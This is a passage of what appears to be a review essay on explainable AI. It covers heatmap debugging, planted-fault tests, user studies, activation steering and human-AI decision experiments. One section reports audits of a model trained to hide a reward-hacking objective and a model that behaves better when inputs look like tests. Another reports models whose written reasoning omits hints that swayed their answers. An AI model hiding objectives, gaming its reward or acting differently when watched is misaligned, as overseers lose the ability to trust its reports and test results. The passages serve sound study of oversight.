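Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, meaning the share of the score it has received, and zᵢⱼ is how much unit i contributed to unit j. If two units contributed 2 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 0.6, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. The shares that reach the pixels add up to the original score.

For one picture, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector heatmap highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Nobody had noticed them in almost ten years. Ordinary testing could not have exposed the problem, because the test photographs had the tags too.

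A highlighted corner only raised a suspicion, so the researchers tested it by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the animal, while the deep network's prediction did not change. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the usual name for such behaviour to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces.

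The tag cannot explain the whole score, since four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. To find out what else the classifier relied on, the researchers shrank the heatmaps for all the horse pictures to a common size and had an algorithm group similar ones. Two groups centred on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. A third centred on horse and rider, and a fourth on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding competitions.

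The same technique exposed a fault in the deep network, which had seemed sound. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the researchers had added to make each picture square. The padding repeated the colours at the picture's edge, which were mostly plain blue in pictures of aeroplanes. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing the fault.

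This is what Newman means by ensuring efficacy. The classifier was accurate for an unacceptable reason, and an explanation led people to that reason. But the circumstances were favourable, because the tag was in its own corner, anyone could see that it had nothing to do with horses, and photographs are easy to edit. Lapuschkin and colleagues also chose the case as a showcase, so we cannot infer from it how often engineers study heatmaps and miss a fault.

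Finding the tag also did not repair the classifier. An engineer could crop the tags out and retrain it, which would improve its efficacy, but the new version would probably score lower on the original test photographs, where the tag is a useful clue.

### Planted faults

Researchers can estimate how reliably explanations reveal faults by introducing known faults. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) did this with four kinds of fault and several attribution methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients.

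For the first fault, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers measured how closely each method's heatmaps resembled an ideal heatmap that highlighted the background, on a scale where 1 means identical. When they adjusted the ideal heatmap to allow for how each method responds to an empty background, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. Without the adjustment, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below 0.08. Most of the methods therefore revealed the fault, though less clearly than one would conclude from the adjusted scores alone.

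Wrong labels were much harder to detect. The researchers swapped the labels on 10 per cent of the training pictures, then compared the heatmaps for a mislabelled picture with those from a network that had learned the same picture with its correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so an engineer would be unlikely to spot the mislabelled pictures from the heatmaps. The heatmaps are probably similar because they show where the evidence is, and a dog labelled as a bird is still in the same part of the picture. Influence functions may work better for this fault, and Adebayo and colleagues call their first trials of them promising.

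For the third fault, the researchers erased part of what a network had learned by resetting its weights one layer at a time, starting from the layer nearest the output. One family of methods, which includes guided backpropagation and some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, kept producing almost the same heatmaps. An engineer using those methods could look at a badly damaged network and see nothing wrong. The result in the tag case does not depend on heatmaps alone, because editing the pictures confirmed it independently.

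Finally, the researchers gave networks kinds of pictures they had not been trained on, such as photographs of clothing for a network trained on handwritten digits. The heatmaps often looked much like those from a network trained on clothing. But for most methods, the two networks' heatmaps ranked the individual pixels in almost unrelated orders, so a visual check could be falsely reassuring.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identify animals. The testers saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. For two of the three heatmap methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. For the third, Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both models. Most testers noticed that the faulty model's heatmaps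 highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway.

Testers rejected models with the other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see without an explanation that the predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may be specific to dog breeds, which many people can recognise. Someone who cannot tell whether a prediction is right might rely more on the heatmap.

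### Cues that nobody suspects

The researchers in the 2020 experiments knew what they were looking for, but an engineer checking a new model usually does not. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays without being told that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images.

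The researchers trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each set, they marked the training pictures of one class with a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the mark, they added it to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if it then assigned more than 85 per cent of these pictures to the marked class, and as sound if it assigned fewer than 10 per cent.

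They then compared heatmaps on the same kind of similarity scale as before. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, tagged pictures: similarity to a heatmap of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model, tagged pictures: similarity to a heatmap of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
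| Faulty and sound models, untagged pictures: similarity to each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, and only somewhat less when the model ignored it. A highlighted tag on a heatmap is therefore a reason to investigate, but not enough to conclude that the model is faulty. This is why the edited photographs were so important in the horse case.

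The last row represents an engineer who has only untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not alert her to the fault. This seems to conflict with three of the four figures, which are low because the faulty model's heatmaps looked different from the sound one's. In practice, though, she has only one model, so she cannot make that comparison. Even if its heatmaps seemed strange, they could not highlight a tag that isn't in the pictures.

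The attribution methods failed to detect blurred backgrounds even when the researchers knew to look for them. Concept activation vectors also missed the blur, but they detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, the results for faulty and sound models were too similar to tell apart.

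The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment. They warned only some of the participants that models might rely on irrelevant cues. The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
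|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. Explanations still had some effect, since participants who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave it a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4. A 3 indicates doubt, but a busy team might well release the model anyway. With a warning, only participants who saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. The sound model's median rating with a warning was 3 instead of 4 among participants who saw concept scores or no explanation, and was unchanged in the other two groups.

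*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations "may be effective" for finding unknown cues. It proposes a measure that works across all types of explanation, which the earlier study lacked. The two papers are compatible, because a measure can detect a difference between two models' explanations that a person looking at one model would miss.

The horse case seems to contradict the 2022 results, because Lapuschkin and colleagues did not suspect the tag either. However, they were looking at pictures that contained it. If a cue appears in a share p of the pictures and an engineer inspects n of them at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

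1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Someone who checks ten randomly chosen heatmaps has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one picture with the tag if a fifth of the pictures have it, but less than a 10 per cent chance if only one in a hundred does. Grouping the heatmaps for a whole dataset improves the odds of finding an irrelevant cue like this, provided that the cue is in the dataset and someone recognises it as irrelevant.

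### Data scientists who misread their tools

Participants in these experiments had little time to learn how the explanations worked, but professionals have also had trouble using explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools to look for common problems in data and models, and surveyed 197 more. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

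One of the two tools was the software package SHAP. The other builds generalised additive models, interpretable models whose charts show each feature's effect separately. Those charts are faithful to the model by design, so some of the data scientists must have misread accurate explanations.

Moshkovitz and colleagues cite this study as a caution about their own 2026 survey, in which most of the 34 respondents said explanation methods had helped them. Fifteen respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Eighteen had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only ten because rigorous research supported it. The respondents' reports that the methods helped are therefore weak evidence that the explanations were right.

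### Turning an explanation into a better model

In 2021, Newman listed improving performance among the best-represented objectives. A year later, *Beyond Explaining* (Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2022) said that people seldom used explanation tools for anything except visualisation and had only recently begun to improve models with them. Both statements can be true if Newman meant an engineer who looks at a heatmap and then cleans up the data by hand, but systematic improvement seems to have been rare when she wrote.

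Weber and colleagues classify the techniques by which part of the training process they change: the training data, the features inside the network, the loss function, the gradient or the model itself.

Changing the data is the most intuitive option. *Explanation-based Data Augmentation for Image Classification* (Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee, 2021) uses concept-based explanations to identify the concepts behind a model's mistakes. These show which kinds of picture are too rare in the training set, and the system automatically adds more of them. For the horse classifier, an engineer could crop out the tags or paste them onto pictures of every other kind of object, so that the tags no longer predict anything. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) notes that disagreement between explanations can help find wrongly labelled records, although the planted-fault tests suggest that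 inspecting heatmaps one at a time would not be enough.

Other techniques work inside the network. *IMPACTX* (2025) describes methods that use explanations to measure how important each internal feature is, then scale, mask or transform those features. Methods that change the gradient use the same kind of information to adjust how much each parameter moves during training. An engineer can also prune the model by removing neurons that explanations link to irrelevant concepts.

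Changing the loss function brings a person's view of the right reasons into training. *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement* (2024) describes a loss term that measures how far the model's attributions are from a person's. Added to the ordinary loss, it gives:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × D(a, g)

Here a is the model's attributions, g marks the features a person considers relevant, D is the distance between a and g, and λ sets the weight given to that distance. In text classification, g might mark the words an annotator underlined.

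The loan model shows what such a penalty can and cannot do. Suppose the lender fitted the model by minimising squared error, the three features are independent, and the district index has a variance of 4. The lender now worries that the index reflects where banks used to lend, so it penalises the district coefficient w, which was 0.02. The part of the total loss that depends on w becomes:

4 × (w − 0.02)² + λ × w²

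This is smallest when w = 0.08 / (4 + λ), so setting λ to 4 halves the coefficient to 0.01. The penalty makes the model slightly less accurate on applicants like those in the training data, raising the average squared error by 0.0004.

The smaller coefficient helps only if circumstances change. If the lender expands into a region where the index has no bearing on repayment, the district term causes an error of 4w², which falls from 0.0016 with the old coefficient to 0.0004 with the new one. To detect this benefit, the lender needs test data in which the misleading relationship no longer holds. It also needs a person to identify the district as the problem, because the explanation only gives the training procedure something to penalise.

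The lender could also delete the district index, which would remove that error entirely. Simple alternatives are less obvious for images, where no single column of data holds the background, but they still need testing before anyone attributes an improvement to explanations.

Weber and colleagues conclude from their experiments that explanations can significantly improve models, including their ability to handle new data, but that success varies with the model, dataset and explanation method. Research on systems that answer questions about pictures gives another reason for caution. Researchers had reported large gains from training these systems to focus on the parts of a picture that people considered relevant, but Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, obtained similar gains by training them to focus on random regions. A simpler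 penalty that needed no human annotations came close to the best results on the same benchmark.

The original systems did improve, but apparently not because they had learned to look in the right place. Random targets probably worked as regularisation, stopping the systems from fitting the training data too closely. Viviano and colleagues similarly found, in two large medical imaging datasets, that controlling a model's heatmaps did little to help it handle new data. Any claim that explanations raise performance therefore needs a comparison with random or deliberately wrong explanations, because accuracy can improve for other reasons.

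### Steering language models

Language models offer a more direct test, because engineers can use what an explanation method finds to change a model's behaviour without training it again. This is called steering. If a direction v in the model's activations represents a concept, adding some of it should make the concept more prominent in the model's text:

new activations = a + α × v

Here a stands for the original activations and α sets the strength. A sparse autoencoder gives one such direction for each feature it finds. An engineer who wants more formal letters could look for a feature that responds to formal writing and add its direction to the activations while the model writes.

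The engineer can get formal letters more simply by asking for them in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on examples. Another simple method, which needs no autoencoder, is to collect texts with and without the concept and use the difference between their average activations as v.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive with either. The difference between averages was among the best methods for detecting a concept in a text, a task on which sparse autoencoders again did poorly.

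For an engineer who already knows what to change, this is strong evidence against using a sparse autoencoder. But the models were small, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. The benchmark also names each concept in advance, so it doesn't test whether a method can find problems the engineer doesn't know about.

### Safety assessments before release

Searching for unknown problems is part of a safety assessment, in which a developer tests a model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour before releasing it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere ran a planted-fault test of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. They then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate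 the model.

Three teams found it. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their techniques included sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. This result is better than the image experiments would suggest, but it does not show how much the explanation methods helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained material about the flaws. They also knew there was something to find, like the participants who were warned in the 2022 study.

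Anthropic has also used these methods on a model it was about to release. A model may behave better when its inputs look like a test, which would make the test results misleading. *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how Anthropic compared the model's internal features at different stages of training and found that some features related to fake or suspicious content had become stronger. When researchers suppressed these features and repeated the behavioural tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, which suggests that the original results were somewhat too favourable.

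As with the edited horse photographs, the researchers changed what they suspected mattered and observed the result. Suppressing features can disrupt a model in other ways, so an increase in misbehaviour is only convincing if suppressing unrelated features does not have the same effect. The developer was also reporting on its own product. The case shows that explanation methods can add something to a safety assessment, but not how often they find a problem that ordinary testing would have missed.

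Such an assessment falls under Newman's "ensure efficacy", applied to faults that could harm people outside the company. One could instead count it as a public use of explanations, and so a counterexample to Newman, because most of the people it might protect do not work for the developer. But the developer's researchers choose the questions, read the results and advise on what to do, and their purpose is to check whether the model behaves acceptably and for acceptable reasons.

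The public benefits if the developer delays or corrects a dangerous model, just as airline passengers benefit from inspections they never see, but the public still cannot judge the model for itself. When a developer keeps a model's weights private, outsiders cannot repeat the analysis and have to rely on what the developer publishes. A bank's supervisor, by contrast, can demand an explanation and withhold approval if it is inadequate. Safety assessments would serve governance in a similar way if independent evaluators had access to the model's internals and some power over its release.

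## Do explanations help users understand and decide?

An engineer who suspects a fault can check an explanation by editing the input or retraining the model. A doctor or loan officer usually has to decide a case using only the information on the screen. An explanation helps them only if it tells them something they wanted to know and that knowledge improves their decisions.

### What users ask

Newman's evidence that XAI neglects users came partly from Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*. They asked 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM what the users of their AI products wanted to understand. Before the interviews, they worked out from the research literature which questions existing explanation methods could answer. They added questions about a system's data, output and performance, which ordinary documentation can address. The resulting question bank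 has nine categories, which for a loan officer might look like this:

| Category | A loan officer's question | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whose past loans did the model learn from? | Documentation |
| Output | What does a score of 0.40 mean, and what should I do with it? | Documentation |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Test results |
| How | Which features matter most overall? | Global feature importance, rules |
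| Why | Why did this applicant score 0.40? | Feature attribution, similar cases |
| Why not | Why did the model not approve her? | Counterfactuals |
| What if | What if she earned 10 thousand dollars more? | Tools that vary one input |
| How to be that | What would get her approved? | Counterfactuals |
| How to still be this | How much could change before the decision did? | Local rules, similar cases |

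Liao and colleagues put the categories on cards and asked the practitioners whether their users raised such questions. They counted 170 user questions across the interviews, and 124 fitted a category. They set aside 22 of the other 46 because they were specific to one product, such as a request for a summary of an article. Most of the remaining 24 were about how the system would change over time, how a user could change it, why it used a particular feature, what a term meant, or how other people had fared with it.

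Existing methods and documentation therefore had some answer to about five in six of the general questions. Users often didn't get one, since only 37.5 per cent of the products explained individual decisions. The available answers were also not always good. Questions about why the system had produced a certain output came up for every product and often ranked highest. Users tended to ask them when an output was surprising, so they really wanted to know why the system had not produced what they expected. One practitioner working on a stock management tool found that LIME could attribute a poor sales forecast to a garment's boot cut but could not answer "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?"

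Performance repeatedly ranked at the bottom, which is surprising because much of the argument for XAI depends on checking whether a system works. The practitioners doubted that an accuracy figure would help anyone judge whether the system was good enough for a particular job. For example, a doctor who would much rather see a false alarm than miss a tumour needs to know which kind of mistake the system tends to make.

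Many users wanted an explanation so they could decide what to do next. A supply-chain manager can do nothing about a delivery delayed by weather, but a smaller problem might take only a phone call to fix. The manager is asking about the delivery as much as about the model. A practitioner who designed for doctors similarly said that doctors disliked a system that showed them how it had reached a treatment recommendation and then left them to accept or reject it.

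The interviews are second-hand evidence because designers described what users ask. All the designers worked for one company, mostly on tools for analysts and other professionals. This matters most for counterfactual questions. Designers recalled only three, but people who use a tool at work have less reason than people refused a loan to ask how to get a different decision.

### A design process built on the questions

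*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) bases the choice of explanation method on users' questions. Designers first collect questions from users and ask why each one matters, then group the questions and decide which to prioritise. Designers and engineers use a guide to match each group to suitable techniques, such as LIME or Shapley values for "why" questions and counterfactuals for "how to be that" questions. Finally, they build a design and revise it against what users said they needed.

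A team tried the process on a system that predicts which hospital patients are at risk of events such as an unplanned admission. Nine doctors and research nurses, four of them from the technology company, produced 54 questions. One participant asked 12. She wanted to know a patient's main risk factors, what medical conditions the patients in the training data had, whether she could adjust the patient's care to reduce the risk, and what had been done for similar patients who did well.

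Attribution can address the doctor's question about risk factors, but her questions about care are much harder. The model predicts admissions from a patient's history and circumstances. A counterfactual might show that the predicted risk would be lower if the patient had been admitted less often in the past, but the doctor can't change that history. To learn which treatment would help, she needs evidence about the effects of treatments, which a model that only predicts admissions doesn't provide. Starting from users' questions is valuable partly because a team can identify the ones its model can't answer before spending months on the wrong explanation.

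### Four things an explanation might achieve

A loan officer who sees an explanation may feel better informed, predict the model's scores more accurately, judge better when to follow the model, or make better lending decisions. Researchers often measure one of these effects and draw conclusions about another.

Whether users feel informed is the easiest outcome to measure, using a questionnaire, but it is the least reliable guide to other outcomes. Asking users to predict the model's output does test their understanding, but Liao, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* that the results are little evidence of success in real tasks.

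Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In a decision with two options, such as approving or refusing a loan, it determines the accuracy of the final decision:

accuracy = P(model right) × P(follow, if right) + P(model wrong) × P(reject, if wrong)

An explanation that only makes people agree with a model more often can leave average accuracy unchanged while making oversight worse. Suppose the model is right in 84 per cent of cases, and officers follow 94 per cent of its correct recommendations and reject 60 per cent of its wrong ones. Their decisions are 88.6 per cent accurate. An explanation that makes the model more convincing might lead them to follow 96 per cent of the correct recommendations but reject only 50 per cent of the wrong ones. Accuracy would still be 88.6 per cent, but the officers would miss half of the model's mistakes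 instead of 40 per cent.

People may make better decisions with an explained model than alone because the model is good, even if the explanation adds nothing. To measure the explanation's effect, researchers have to compare the decisions people make using the same model with and without the explanation.

### Predicting apartment prices with a transparent model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) made that comparison in four experiments with 3,800 people. The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Within each group, half saw the model's coefficients and half saw only its prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which, with one exception, both models gave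 the same rounded price, so almost any difference in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it in the sense that many researchers test. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without coefficients followed theirs. Following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because on typical apartments the model's predictions were better than the participants' final estimates. They reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but a second experiment with 750 new people did not reproduce that difference.

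The last two apartments were odd. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model valued it far too highly because it added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom. People who saw the coefficients were in the best position to notice this, yet their estimates stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those of people who saw no coefficients. The second experiment reproduced this result.

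A third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model after making their own estimate:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates 800,000 dollars, sees a prediction of one million and settles on 900,000 has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. Participants gave the clear two-feature model about the same weight as the opaque eight-feature one. However, those who saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. The researchers suspected that estimating first had let people notice the strange layout before the numbers took up their attention.

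They tested this suspicion in the fourth experiment by showing some participants a message that pointed out unusual apartments. Without the message, seeing the coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model, but the message almost eliminated this disadvantage. A simple warning therefore helped people detect errors more than seeing the whole model did. Because the coefficients were perfectly faithful, this result is a reason to doubt that interpretable models will solve the problem.

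The participants were members of the public recruited online, with no experience of valuing property and little at stake. An estate agent would probably have noticed unaided that three bathrooms are odd for a one-bedroom apartment. Using only two odd apartments also limits what can be concluded about mistakes in general, although the result was repeated and so is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Teams of equally accurate people and models

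Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in almost all the experiments that seemed to show explanations help people decide, the AI system would have done better by itself. In one, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with an AI system's help, while the system alone was right 87 per cent of the time. When the system does better by itself, an explanation that simply persuades people to agree with it will look helpful.

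Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate, so that people could not improve their accuracy just by agreeing with the AI. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people completed each version of each task. Everyone who had help from the AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

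On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 per cent and the system alone 84. Together they did better than either alone, scoring 89 when people saw only the system's confidence and 88 when the screen also highlighted the words behind its answer. The difference between 89 and 88 was not statistically significant, and explanations brought no significant improvement on the other two tasks either.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, an argument for the system's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as with the loan officers. The researchers tried to prevent this by also explaining the alternative answer whenever the system was unsure. People then agreed with the system less on those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

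Better explanations might not have solved the problem either. One of the researchers wrote some explanations by hand. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of people who saw these handwritten, adaptive explanations rated the system's help as useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group's decisions were no more accurate. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, so these explanations contained no information about the model's calculation. That part of the experiment shows how people respond to a persuasive argument for an answer, which a chatbot may also give them.

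The book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong, highlighting the words behind its answer raised people's accuracy by 5 per cent compared with showing confidence alone. People could easily spot most of the system's mistakes on books, so participants may have learned to distrust it. An explanation seems more likely to help people catch an error when they already know enough to recognise one.

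### Results across hundreds of experiments

Results from single experiments depend heavily on the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), a fairly large gain, but they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI system, by 0.23.

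Neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence made a significant difference to either result, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might give such features less attention. Whether the person or the system was better at the task mattered more. In one set of experiments they describe, the AI system was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. People were worse than the system at spotting fake reviews, and with its help they scored 69 per cent, below the system alone. They were better than the system at identifying birds, scoring 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help. People who know a task well can probably also tell when to ignore the system's advice.

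An average effect can be non-significant because explanations help in some settings and harm in others. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers to see whether participants were given the right answer after each case. Only 10 papers included any participants who were. Without this feedback, an explanation gives people a reason to believe the system but no way to judge whether such reasons are good.

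More recently, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, this time with AI agents finding the papers and extracting the numbers. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, though only 171 of the results allowed a comparison with the AI system alone. The table shows how people working with AI compared with the better of the two alone:

| Analysis | Experiments or conditions included | Difference (g) | 95% interval |
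|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Berger and colleagues | Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Berger and colleagues | Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
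| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Generative AI | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The contrast between explanations with and without feedback is the most hopeful result for XAI, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 24 results combine explanations with feedback, and their interval includes zero. No experiment in the collection assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. A positive figure for explanations with feedback also does not show that the explanations produced it. In the beer and book experiments, participants learned after every review whether they were right, and they beat the AI system equally well with and without explanations.

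The newest analysis also offers some support for explanations. Compared with working alone, people gained more from generative AI in experiments where the system gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a question for future experiments, because they tested many overlapping characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

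If the association is real, it may reflect a change in what counts as an explanation. A heatmap highlights part of the input, whereas a language model can give a student the missing step in a proof. The student may do better because she has learned some mathematics, without learning anything about the model. That would be a good reason to provide explanations, but not evidence that people understand the system.

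### Advice for people who want a different decision

The participants in these experiments make the decision, but a rejected loan applicant has no recommendation to accept or overrule. She wants recourse, and she is usually given a counterfactual explanation.

The advice is most useful when a person only has to correct information, such as a late payment recorded by mistake, rather than change her life. One healthcare organisation hoped to offer this kind of recourse by telling Medicare applicants how to fix errors in their forms. Such corrections take little effort, and they also improve the organisation's decisions.

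Most other changes are harder to make. The rejected applicant earned 30 thousand dollars and needed 55 thousand, a rise of 83 per cent. This counts as actionable under a method that can alter only income, because incomes do go up, but hardly anyone could achieve such a rise within a year. Waiting for an old late payment to leave her record might be far easier, if she can do without the loan until then. The distance that a method minimises reflects neither her prospects at work nor how urgently she needs the money, so she would be better off with several options than with only the one at the smallest distance.

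Accurate advice can also be much harder for some people to follow than for others, for reasons they can't control. In the two-group example, applicants in group B would on average have to earn $20,000 more than otherwise identical people in group A to make up for their districts.

Some advice works only while the lender's model stays the same. Suppose the applicant reaches an income of 55 thousand dollars after two years, but the lender has retrained the model and each extra thousand now adds 0.003 instead of 0.004. Her score is 0.485, so the lender rejects her again. An income of 60 thousand would have been enough under both models. Offering real recourse is a business decision that no explanation method can make. The lender could recommend a target with a margin like this, or promise to honour the original target for a fixed period.

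Applicants may also change their scores without becoming more likely to repay. If a district index of 7 raises the score, a counterfactual could encourage someone to rent a room in a richer district and use that address. If enough people did this, the index would predict repayment less well, and the lender would have good reason to drop it. The applicants would then be paying rent on a room that no longer helped their score. Advice to reduce debt or pay bills on time is safer for both applicants and lenders because doing these things probably makes repayment more likely.

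Little is known about whether counterfactual advice helps people get loans. To find out, a trial would have to compare applicants who received the advice with similar applicants who received only a refusal. Questionnaires about whether a counterfactual seems clear or fair can't replace such a trial, just as ratings of usefulness couldn't replace one for the beer reviews.

### Explanations that language models write

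Many people now get explanations mainly as prose from a chatbot. They can ask why it gave an answer and then ask about its reply, so they can pursue the kind of follow-up questions that IBM's designers had heard from users. But the chatbot's explanation may not describe what led to the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer by adding an influence they control. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and gave plausible reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern. Across 13 reasoning tasks, such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

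Later models that reason at length before they answer can still leave out what influenced their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, inserted hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was C. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did so in 25 per cent of these cases on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1.

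These tests use artificial hints, and developers have since replaced both models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The tests also detect only one kind of failure, since a model passes if it mentions the hint, even if the rest of its reasoning had no effect on the answer. But failing to mention the hint is a serious omission for users, who would judge three paragraphs of plausible argument for answer C quite differently if they knew the model had been told C was right.

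A developer can instead have the language model put another method's results into words. *MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that takes a question, such as why a patient is likely to have diabetes, selects a suitable explanation method, runs it and summarises the result in prose. Twenty people who worked or studied in AI tried the system, and more than 90 per cent responded positively when asked whether it had helped them build trust in the AI.

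Their trust was not well founded. The explanations scored 25 per cent on an automatic measure of how far the prose agreed with the results it was meant to summarise. Chari and colleagues, summarising the work, report faithfulness of about 70 per cent, but that figure describes the feature attributions before the language model rewrote them. The automatic measure may be too harsh, and the language models dated from 2024. Even so, the study shows how easily people can approve of an explanation without being able to tell whether it is accurate.

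Other researchers would stop trying to describe the model's calculation. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. They argue that practitioners mostly need to know why a recommendation makes sense, rather than how the algorithm reached it. For example, a nurse who sees a new dosage could use an explanation of why patients with weak kidneys need a different dose, but has little use for knowing that kidney function contributed +0.15 to the model's output.

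This is much closer to what the doctors in the hospital project asked for. But a language model can usually make a wrong recommendation sound sensible too. A nurse who reads a correct paragraph about kidneys may accept a dosage that the system based on an error in the patient's record. Meske and colleagues recognise that keeping such explanations faithful and medically valid is an unsolved problem. A partial remedy would be to present the medical reasoning as background that the nurse can check against a source, separate from any statement about what the system did.

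### Neglected, or tried without success

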